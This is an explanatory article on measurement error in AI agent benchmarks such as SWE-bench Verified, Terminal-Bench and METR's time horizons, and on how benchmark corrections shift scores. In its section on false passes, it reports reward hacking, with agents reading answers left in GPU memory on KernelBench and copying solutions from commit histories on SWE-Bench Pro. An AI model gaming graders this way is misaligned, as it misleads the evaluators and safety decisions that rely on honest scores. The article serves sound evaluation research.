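# Measurement error in AI agent benchmarks and the trustworthiness of benchmark corrections

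## What an agent benchmark score measures and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or operate a website, and continue based on the results. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks together with a grader, which decides whether each attempt passes. The grader can be software tests, an answer key, a second model acting as judge, or a person. The model's developer usually publishes a single score, the share of tasks the agent passed. Readers use this score as evidence for a capability estimate, a statement about what the model can do.

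Such estimates can be wrong for mundane reasons. A test may require a function name that the task never mentioned, the model's training data may contain the solutions, or the agent may have had a lucky run. Benchmark makers increasingly try to fix these problems after release. Their fixes change the scores, so readers must decide whether to trust the original score or the corrected one.

### One task, from prompt to score

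SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the researchers behind SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark. Each task starts from a real problem that someone reported, and someone else fixed, in one of twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A function called `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and a user posted a few lines of code that reproduced the crash. The agent receives the text of that report and the project's code from before the repair, but it does not see the repair or the tests used to grade its solution.

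The model works through a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and limits. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the output. This repeats until the model stops or hits a limit. The grader then runs two groups of hidden tests on the edited copy of the code. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed (here, a line checking that `kernS` returns `2*x/(x-1)`). The second group passed before the edit and should still pass, which catches edits that break something else. The attempt passes only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

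Errors can enter at each of these steps, starting with the task text, which may not match the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, describes a task whose prompt shows an output line with one leading space, while the hidden tests require two. An agent that follows the prompt exactly therefore fails. This is a false failure, meaning that the grader fails an attempt that did what the task asked. The missing information is often more substantial. In one SWE-bench task, a user complains that a setting called `copy` has no effect, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's maintainers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read.

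A benchmark score can also be wrong because of contamination, which is the exposure of a model to the benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and in its written reasoning it recalled that the parameter was introduced around Django 4.1. Its code may be perfectly good, but it passed by remembering a detail that it could hardly have worked out from the prompt. Fixing the grader alone would not remove that memory.

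The scaffold also affects an agent's score. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that some models often could not call the tools their scaffold provided, and each such run counted as a failure. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's published scores on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Each score correctly describes the model in one scaffold, but it misleads when someone reads it as the most the model can do.

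A mark of "failed" also does not show what kind of failure occurred. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether the agent solved the task from whether the run ended normally with something the grader could evaluate, which a pass rate combines. A run can end normally without solving the task, or crash after doing enough to earn credit. Time limits can stop a run before it ends normally. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and frontier models then rarely or never ran out of time.

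Even when a run ends normally, the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because models generate their actions partly by chance. This is random error, which scatters results in both directions and shrinks as attempts accumulate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the AI evaluation organisation METR keeps up to date, reports that on tasks of middling difficulty for GPT-5, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Systematic error pushes results in the same direction every time. The two-space test always fails an agent that follows the prompt, so extra attempts make the score more precise but leave it just as wrong.

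The grader can also pass an attempt that does not do what the task asked, which is called a false pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found false passes in the airline section of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returns empty responses also passes those tasks. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o.

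In reward hacking, an agent passes a test by exploiting a weakness in the grader instead of doing the intended task. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics processors. It left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where submitted code could read them. SWE-Bench Pro had a similar problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis dropped that benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes. Unlike contamination, this copying happens during the test, and a better-sealed test environment can stop it.

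An average score depends on which tasks someone chose to include. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones Epoch could validate on its own machines, and notes a major upgrade of its scaffold in February 2026. So two scores under the same benchmark name can come from somewhat different tests.

### From the score to the ability

The last step is to infer an ability from the score, and this inference can be wrong even when every pass and every failure is correct. The ability a benchmark is meant to measure, such as skill at software engineering, is called a construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, sets a demanding standard under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Its example is an imaginary coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial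 site. The scores are stable and the rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site, so the benchmark measures memory rather than coding skill.

SWE-bench Verified has a smaller gap between its score and the ability it is meant to measure. Brand and Denain report that nearly half the tasks come from Django, and that about 90% are fixes an experienced engineer could finish within an hour. They conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own. Such a score would not show that models can design a system or work in a private codebase that no model has seen.

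Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for linking an agent's ability to its score. An agent should be able to succeed at a task if and only if it has the target ability, and the grader should report a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench violates the first condition because it passed without any knowledge of airline tickets. A faulty patch violates the second when it passes tests that check too little.

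### The 50% time horizon

Much of the evidence on autonomous capability is expressed as task length instead of a pass rate. A pass rate of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were, so METR measures difficulty by how long skilled people take. For most tasks, it times paid professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. An agent then attempts every task several times. Its success rate generally falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to that decline. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts 50% success. For GPT-5 it was around 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first task suite, TH1.

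The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of eight hours also does not mean that a model can do a professional's working day. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade, and the people METR timed started them without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer.

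All the errors described above can affect the passes and failures that go into the curve, and the human times add substantial error of their own. In a March analysis of its method, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks often have no timed attempt. When METR (2026) released the suite's next version, TH1.1, in January, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

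The resulting estimates are imprecise. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors wrote for METR in January 2026 that they had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

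### Three kinds of change that people call corrections

A correction, in the strict sense, is a change meant to remove errors from a benchmark or its analysis without changing what the benchmark measures. A revision is any new version. In practice, the distinction is unclear because benchmark makers describe three different kinds of change as fixes.

Benchmark maintainers repair faulty tasks. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks by rewriting unclear instructions, repairing the environments in which the agent works, and adjusting unreliable graders. A good repair removes the defect without changing the ability the task requires.

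They also change which tasks are in the set. In the same update, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks: two with public solutions, two that models refused to attempt, two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two that all the latest models solved five times out of five. The last two had no defects but no longer distinguished between models. That is a fair reason to drop them, but doing so lowers the average of every model that passed them. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, removing two that it passes lowers its score from 60% to 59.2% (58 of 98) with no change in its ability. Adding harder tasks also lowers scores this way, but by more.

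Some corrections change only the statistics. METR found that a penalty in its curve-fitting made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, although METR reran no agents and changed no tasks. This kind of correction is the easiest for an outsider to check, since METR publishes its data and analysis code and anyone can fit the curves with and without the penalty.

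Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect part of this distinction. The first number changes when the tasks, prompts, tools or resources change, so the agents must run again. The second changes when only the grader changes, so the maintainers can regrade existing attempts. The third changes for updates that don't affect existing scores.

Many updates combine different kinds of change. TH1.1 altered 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, increasing the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and METR changed the software that runs the agents at the same time. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR believes the new suite is better and describes the result as a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The 55% rise therefore can't be read as the size of an error in the old estimate.

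### Which way the errors point

A correction can raise or lower an estimate, because both false failures and false passes occur. Which kind people find depends heavily on where they look. The annotators who screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified in 2024 answered two set questions about false failures, which were whether the description left out something essential and whether the tests would fail valid solutions. Tests that were too easy to game went in a free-text field for other problems. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, which excluded any task that o3 passed every time because of a weak test. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench detects false passes but misses false failures.

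METR checks for scoring errors in both directions, but at different stages. It tries to remove spurious failures while setting up the scaffold on a small group of development tasks. After the full set of runs, it searches for reward hacks, which human reviewers then re-score. If a benchmark's corrections have only ever raised its scores, the benchmark may have been too harsh, or the checkers may have examined only the runs marked as failures. Searching the passes equally carefully could show which explanation is right.

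The direction of the error matters in practice. OpenAI uses such scores in deployment decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, and warns that flawed evaluations can lead to "misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. False failures make a safety case look better supported than it is when it argues that a model cannot carry out some dangerous task, and false passes do the same when it relies on something the model does well, such as finding security holes before attackers do. A developer who removes only one of the two errors may leave one of these arguments as weak as before.

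## How noise, flawed tasks and leaked answers bias a score

False passes raise a score and false failures lower it. A benchmark with both can underrate a strong agent, since most of its attempts are correct and can only be misgraded as failures, and overrate a weak agent, whose mostly wrong attempts can be misgraded as passes. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and benchmark researchers have adopted their calculations.

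### The misclassification formula

Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, the share of its attempts that do what the task asked. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the grader passes, and *b* the false-failure rate, the share of correct attempts that it fails. Correct attempts make up a share *p* of the total, and the grader passes 1 − *b* of them. Wrong attempts make up the other 1 − *p*, and the grader passes *a* of those. Adding the two gives

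expected score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

and subtracting the true rate *p* leaves the bias:

bias = a(1 − p) − bp

Suppose the grader passes 5% of wrong attempts and fails 15% of correct ones. A model that truly succeeds on 10% of tasks gets 8.5 points from its correct attempts and 4.5 from its wrong ones, so it scores 13%, which is 3 points too high. A model that truly succeeds on 80% gets 68 points from its correct attempts and 1 from its wrong ones, so it scores 69%, which is 11 points too low. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of wrong attempts that pass and *b* is the share of correct attempts that fail. That rate is 25% here, so models below 25% score too high and models above it score too low.

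The true gap between the two models is 70 points, but the gap between their scores is 56, because each extra point of true success adds only 1 − *a* − *b* points to the score, or 0.8 in this example. Statisticians call that quantity Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong attempts equally often. As long as it is positive and the error rates are the same for every model, the grader shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps the models in the right order. An agent that never succeeds would score 5% here and a perfect one 85%, so someone who saw scores level off at 85% could easily mistake a limit of the grader for a limit of the models.

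False passes distort low scores the most. In the example, more than a third of the weak model's passes are false (4.5 of 13 points), compared with about one in seventy for the strong model. This is a problem for anyone watching for the first signs of a dangerous ability, because those signs are low scores.

The rates *a* and *b* are averages, but a flaw usually affects one particular task. Suppose 10 tasks out of 100 have tests that fail every correct solution, and all 10 are hard. The flaw doesn't lower the score of a weak model that can solve only 30 easy tasks, so its *b* is zero. A model that can solve all 100 scores 90%, so its *b* is 10%. Li (2026) points out in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that a grader can treat every model alike on each task and still have different average error rates for different models.

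### Running the formula backwards

Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (score − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the strong model this gives (0.69 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.80, as it should. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to graders that are language models.

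*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes the ways the formula can fail. If *a* + *b* = 1, the denominator is zero and the score carries no information about the true rate. The formula can also return impossible values. With the error rates above, a score of 3% becomes −2.5% and a score of 90% becomes 106%. An impossible value can mean that the error rates came from data unlike the data being corrected, though in a small sample it can also arise by chance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives an extreme case from a deployed transaction agent. In one batch, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic check had reported none, so the formula could only return zero or less.

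Even when the corrected score is a possible value, it may be very imprecise. Dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* magnifies the noise in the score, and the error rates are only estimates. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large mostly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. A benchmark audit that checks a few dozen attempts has the same problem.

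Corrections fail most seriously when error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both truly succeed on half the tasks. The grader has the usual error rates for the first, but it passes 15% of the second model's wrong attempts instead of 5%, perhaps because they look more polished. The scores are 45% and 50%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 50% and 56.25%. The correction widens a gap that should not exist from 5 points to 6.25 because it divides the gap by Youden's index, and it would widen the gap much more with a poor grader.

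*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

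Li found a similar problem with coding agents. Li tested whether a judge model could tell if a new version of an agent improved on the old one, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that shared a scaffold but differed in model or settings. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted more of the failed patches when the agent was more capable. Some of those patches may have been correct, because Li used the benchmark's own tests as the reference, and those tests sometimes fail correct patches. Li had not yet had people review the patches independently.

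The obvious remedy is to check a sample of each model's own attempts. Fiedler prefers an estimator that starts from such a sample and uses the judge only to reduce noise. In the biology case, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, so even this estimator is unreliable when the judge is close to guessing. Using the judge also saves little labour. In Li's comparisons of two versions, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%.

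### Repairing only one kind of error

Benchmark maintainers who can't estimate the error rates well can try to remove the errors instead. If they fix every false failure in the running example but leave the false passes alone, *b* becomes zero and the two models score 14.5% and 81%, both of which are now too high.

| True success rate | Original score | Only false failures fixed | Only false passes fixed |
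|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 28.75% | 21.25% |
| 80% | 69% | 81% | 68% |

Fixing the false failures still greatly improves the strong model's estimate, from 11 points too low to 1 point too high. But it makes the estimate worse for the weak model, and for every other model with a true rate below 2*a*/(2*a* + *b*), or 40% in this example. Whether a one-sided repair helps therefore depends on the model, and maintainers who test it only on the current leader will probably see its largest benefit.

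A repair can also introduce the opposite error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a grader that required answers to open-ended questions to match the reference answer exactly. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser matching rule cut the rejections to 19 but accepted 2 wrong answers. The looser rule scores a model that is usually right more accurately, but it would raise the score of a model that is always wrong from 0% to about 8%.

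An audit can be one-sided even when the auditors judge every case fairly. If they review only the tasks that a model failed, they can uphold a failure, which leaves the score unchanged, overturn it, which adds a pass, or throw out the task, which reduces the number of tasks they divide by. None of these rulings can lower the score. Rerunning only the failed tasks has the same effect, because an agent that solves a task half the time will pass it 75% of the time if it gets a second try after a failure. Auditing only the passed tasks can't raise the score, because overturning a pass or throwing out a passed task can only lower it.

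In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited four of the six question-and-answer benchmarks they studied. The audit was one-sided because, to save the experts' time, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had got wrong on every attempt. They excluded any they found flawed. Many of the flaws were clearly real. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same number.

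The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the set shrank from 202 questions to 116 and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions that a model always fails would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82% without any change in the model's answers. If the 86 questions were defective, removing them was right, but the higher score doesn't show whether there are false passes among the remaining questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's failures guided the choice of questions, which may also have favoured that model. On three of these four benchmarks, it gained more than either of the other two models the physicists tested.

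The same project also corrected CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. Here the physicists audited passes as well as failures, so their corrections could lower the score as well as raise it. They repaired 29 problems, dropped one, and kept the same grader, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This rise is stronger evidence that the flawed problems had been holding the score down.

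### Leaked answers

Contamination needs a separate formula, because the grader makes no error when it passes a correct solution that the model remembered. Let *p* now be the rate at which the model would succeed without the leak. Let *c* be the share of tasks that leaked into its training data, and *m* the probability that a leak rescues an attempt that would otherwise fail. The model gains a pass only if it would have failed, the task leaked, and the memory is good enough to help. The score therefore rises by

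cm(1 − p)

If 30% of tasks have leaked and a leaked answer turns a failure into a success half the time, a model with a true score of 20% gains 12 points and a model with a true score of 80% gains 3. The stronger model gains less because it fails fewer tasks without the leak. If both models had the same exposure, the measured gap between them would be 51 points instead of the true 60.

Unequal exposure is worse because it can rank models in the wrong order. With this leak, a model that would otherwise score 70% scores 74.5% and passes an unexposed model at 73%. The values of *c* and *m* here are illustrative. To measure *m* directly, a researcher would need to compare the same model with and without exposure to the answers. The formula applies when the leaked tasks are about as hard as the rest. If they are harder, the gain is larger because the model would have failed more of them without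 the leak.

That failure rate is highest on tasks that no one can solve from the description, such as those whose tests require a name that the prompt never mentions. A model that hasn't seen the solutions fails all of these tasks, so a leak can raise the pass rate most on them. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 are like this, and two models can each solve 90% of the other 90 without help. The first model hasn't seen any solutions and scores 81%. The second has seen them all and remembers enough to pass half of the tasks it would otherwise fail. It gains 4.5 passes on the ordinary tasks and 5 on the unsolvable ones, for a score of 90.5%. The unsolvable tasks therefore account for more than half of its advantage, though they make up only a tenth of the benchmark.

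As models improve, unsolvable tasks make up a larger share of the tasks they still fail. Differences between the top scores then depend increasingly on which models have seen the answers. GPT-5.2's memory of the unmentioned Django parameter shows how this can happen on SWE-bench Verified.

Contamination also affects false failures on these tasks. The clean model may have written good code for all of them and still failed, while the exposed model had been exposed to the detail that the tests required. In the first formula, exposure lowers a model's false-failure rate. Error rates can therefore differ between models for this reason too, which makes it unsafe to apply the same correction to all of them.

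If the maintainers add the missing details to the 10 prompts, and both models then solve those tasks as often as the rest, the clean model rises from 81% to 90% and the exposed model from 90.5% to 95%. The exposed model's lead falls from 9.5 points to 5. It keeps those 5 points because its memory of leaked answers still helps on the ordinary tasks. Replacing the leaked tasks with new ones would remove that advantage, but *Design*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, warns that developers can still train for the kind of task a benchmark uses without seeing the new tasks.

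### Random noise

The biases described so far do not shrink when a benchmark gets larger. Random noise does, and its usual measure is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for a pass rate *s* on *n* independent tasks as

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

If a model passes 88% of 43 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±10 points. With 500 tasks at the same pass rate, the interval would be just under ±3 points. These figures treat the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, because the aim is to measure a skill, not performance on 43 particular problems. Benchmark makers rarely choose tasks at random, so the interval covers only part of the uncertainty.

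The usual interval is also too narrow on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual formula when samples are large. With 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%. For 38 passes out of 43, the usual interval runs from 79% to 98% and the Wilson interval from 76% to 95%. For 43 out of 43, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 92% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of tasks, but agent benchmarks seldom have that many.

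Running each task several times reduces the noise from chance within each attempt, but not the noise from which tasks are in the set. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. Two attempts per task instead of one reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two thirds, the same reduction as using three times as many tasks with one attempt each. Repeating tasks that the agent always passes or always fails doesn't reduce the noise at all.

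Repetition does not remove the effect of a task's wording either. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, start from classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus an error that averages to zero. They reworded benchmark questions and compared the results with those for the original wording. In 38 of 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by as much as 15 points in either direction.

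Comparisons between two models are less noisy if both attempt the same tasks. Miller recommends averaging the differences between their scores on each task, which largely cancels out the effect of task difficulty. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance. Even so, small differences take many tasks to detect. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of one third, Miller's formula gives about 970 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Repeated attempts help when chance also affects each attempt. With 198 tasks, making ten attempts at each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5.

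Tasks that share a source also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks, because an agent tends to do well or badly on all of them. This increases the variance of the score by a factor of roughly 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of tasks from each source and *ρ* is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same source. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this correlation tripled the standard error.

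The effect is milder on SWE-bench Verified. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew sets of 40 tasks from the results of 129 public submissions. Scores on 40 random tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.0 points when the tasks came from only two software projects, 20 from each, making the set about as informative as 26 random tasks. The effect is much larger for maths problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 such problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10.

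When a benchmark's tasks come from only one or two projects, its own results aren't enough to estimate how much extra noise this adds to a score. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, intervals based on two projects contained the true score 53% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and those based on one project never did. Results from earlier models can help with the estimate. Ten past submissions were enough to predict the extra noise for a typical new one to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

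### Picking the best of many scores

Noise that averages out to zero still biases a score upward when someone reports only the highest of several results. Suppose a developer tries ten scaffolds, all with a true success rate of 60%, and each result has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest result will be about 64.6% on average, because the largest of ten such draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 scaffolds, it would be about 67.5%.

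The same thing happens on a leaderboard, where the top model is likely to be both good and lucky. If all the models attempt the same tasks, an easy set of tasks raises everyone's score and has little effect on which model ranks first. Errors in the ranking come mainly from noise that differs between models, so running more attempts per task helps a ranking more than it helps a single score.

Rerunning the winner removes the luck of the original attempts, but detecting the advantage of a scaffold tuned to these particular tasks takes new tasks. Hiding the tasks is only a partial defence, because a developer who submits many versions can learn from the published scores alone. *Design* describes the Ladder algorithm, which slows this down. The operator publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that score, so the developer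 learns almost nothing from most submissions.

Selection also complicates the comparison of scores before and after a correction. If maintainers fix a benchmark and rerun the leading model, its score will tend to fall even if the fix changed nothing, because the model is unlikely to repeat the luck that helped put it first. A model chosen because it did badly will tend to score higher when rerun. Rerunning the leader on the old version as well would show how much of the fall was luck.

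## Experiments that change one test condition

A researcher can find out how much a test condition matters by keeping the model fixed, changing that condition and comparing the scores. The difference could be due to chance, so it helps to know first how much scores vary when nothing is changed.

### Identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between identical runs. They tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures (temperature sets how much chance enters a model's choice of words), and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 21.4% on its worst run and 26.4% on its best. The median standard deviation between runs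 was 1.5 points.

For Qwen3-32B in that scaffold, the standard deviation was 1.4 points around an average of 23.9%. Miller's formula, which also includes chance in which tasks are in the set, gives 1.9 points for the same score. Comparing the squares of the two numbers suggests that about half of the random variation came from chance within attempts, which reruns can average out.

Scores at temperature zero varied about as much as before, although in theory a model at that setting repeats itself exactly. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation to rounding and other small numerical differences in the software and hardware that run the model. A tiny difference early in a run can change the rest of it. In two runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then planned to "search for" a class in one run and to "check" the source code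 in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero also lowered one model's average score. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, a drop far too large to be noise. Devstral 2 scored about 63.5% at both settings. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore lower a model's score without making it more precise.

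Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, it takes about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement, and 36 runs to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point improvement.

Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent succeeds. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it passed 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is more useful for assessing the risks of an agent that can keep trying, while the 15.5% figure is more useful for deciding whether to rely on it.

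Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit for office work in real business software. On one expense-claim task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and then 0.70. Either model could look far better than the other, depending on which run someone reported. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs, which looks more like a systematic failure than bad luck.

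### Memory limits and crashed runs

The computer that an agent works on can also change its score. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to memory limits. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded Terminal-Bench's recommended memory for that task, even briefly, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated short overruns.

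Anthropic ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

The extra resources had two effects. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was within the noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by only another 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4 points, because agents could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory. On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of data science packages. Under a tight limit, the installation runs out of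 memory before they have written any of the solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

Raising the memory limit to about three times the recommended amount acts like a correction, since it removes crashes and leaves the tasks about as difficult as before. Raising it further changes the ability being tested, because agents can then succeed by making use of a large machine instead of writing economical code. Anthropic recommends setting the limit where crashes become rare but scores haven't yet clearly risen. Other benchmarks will need different limits. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

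Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups match. It has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, perhaps because the servers running the models slow down when busy, but it hasn't measured this.

Outside evaluators usually reach a model through a company that hosts it, so the host is another test condition. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI describes sending the same science questions to the same open models through different hosts. Some hosts returned errors, and others cut answers short. Epoch counted errors that persisted after three retries as failures, which lowered the scores. With one host, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort because the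 setting wasn't passed on correctly. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

### Changing the scaffold

Changing the scaffold often moves a score more than rerunning the benchmark or changing the memory limit does. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences between scaffolds of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-Bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

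Small experiments can exaggerate the effect of changing a test condition. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on the retail section of τ-bench differed by 27 percentage points between scaffolds. The test had 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the difference was four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise from single attempts at about two tasks. One scaffold came last for all three models tested, which is harder to attribute to chance.

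A scaffold can affect some models' scores more than others, which changes how the models compare. In runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral 2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 63.5% to 31.4% in a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote. In R2E-Gym, Devstral 2 scored 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4%. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may explain its small gain there, but most of the change came from Devstral 2 losing almost half of its score. Each result came from ten runs, so chance can't explain the loss of a 32-point lead.

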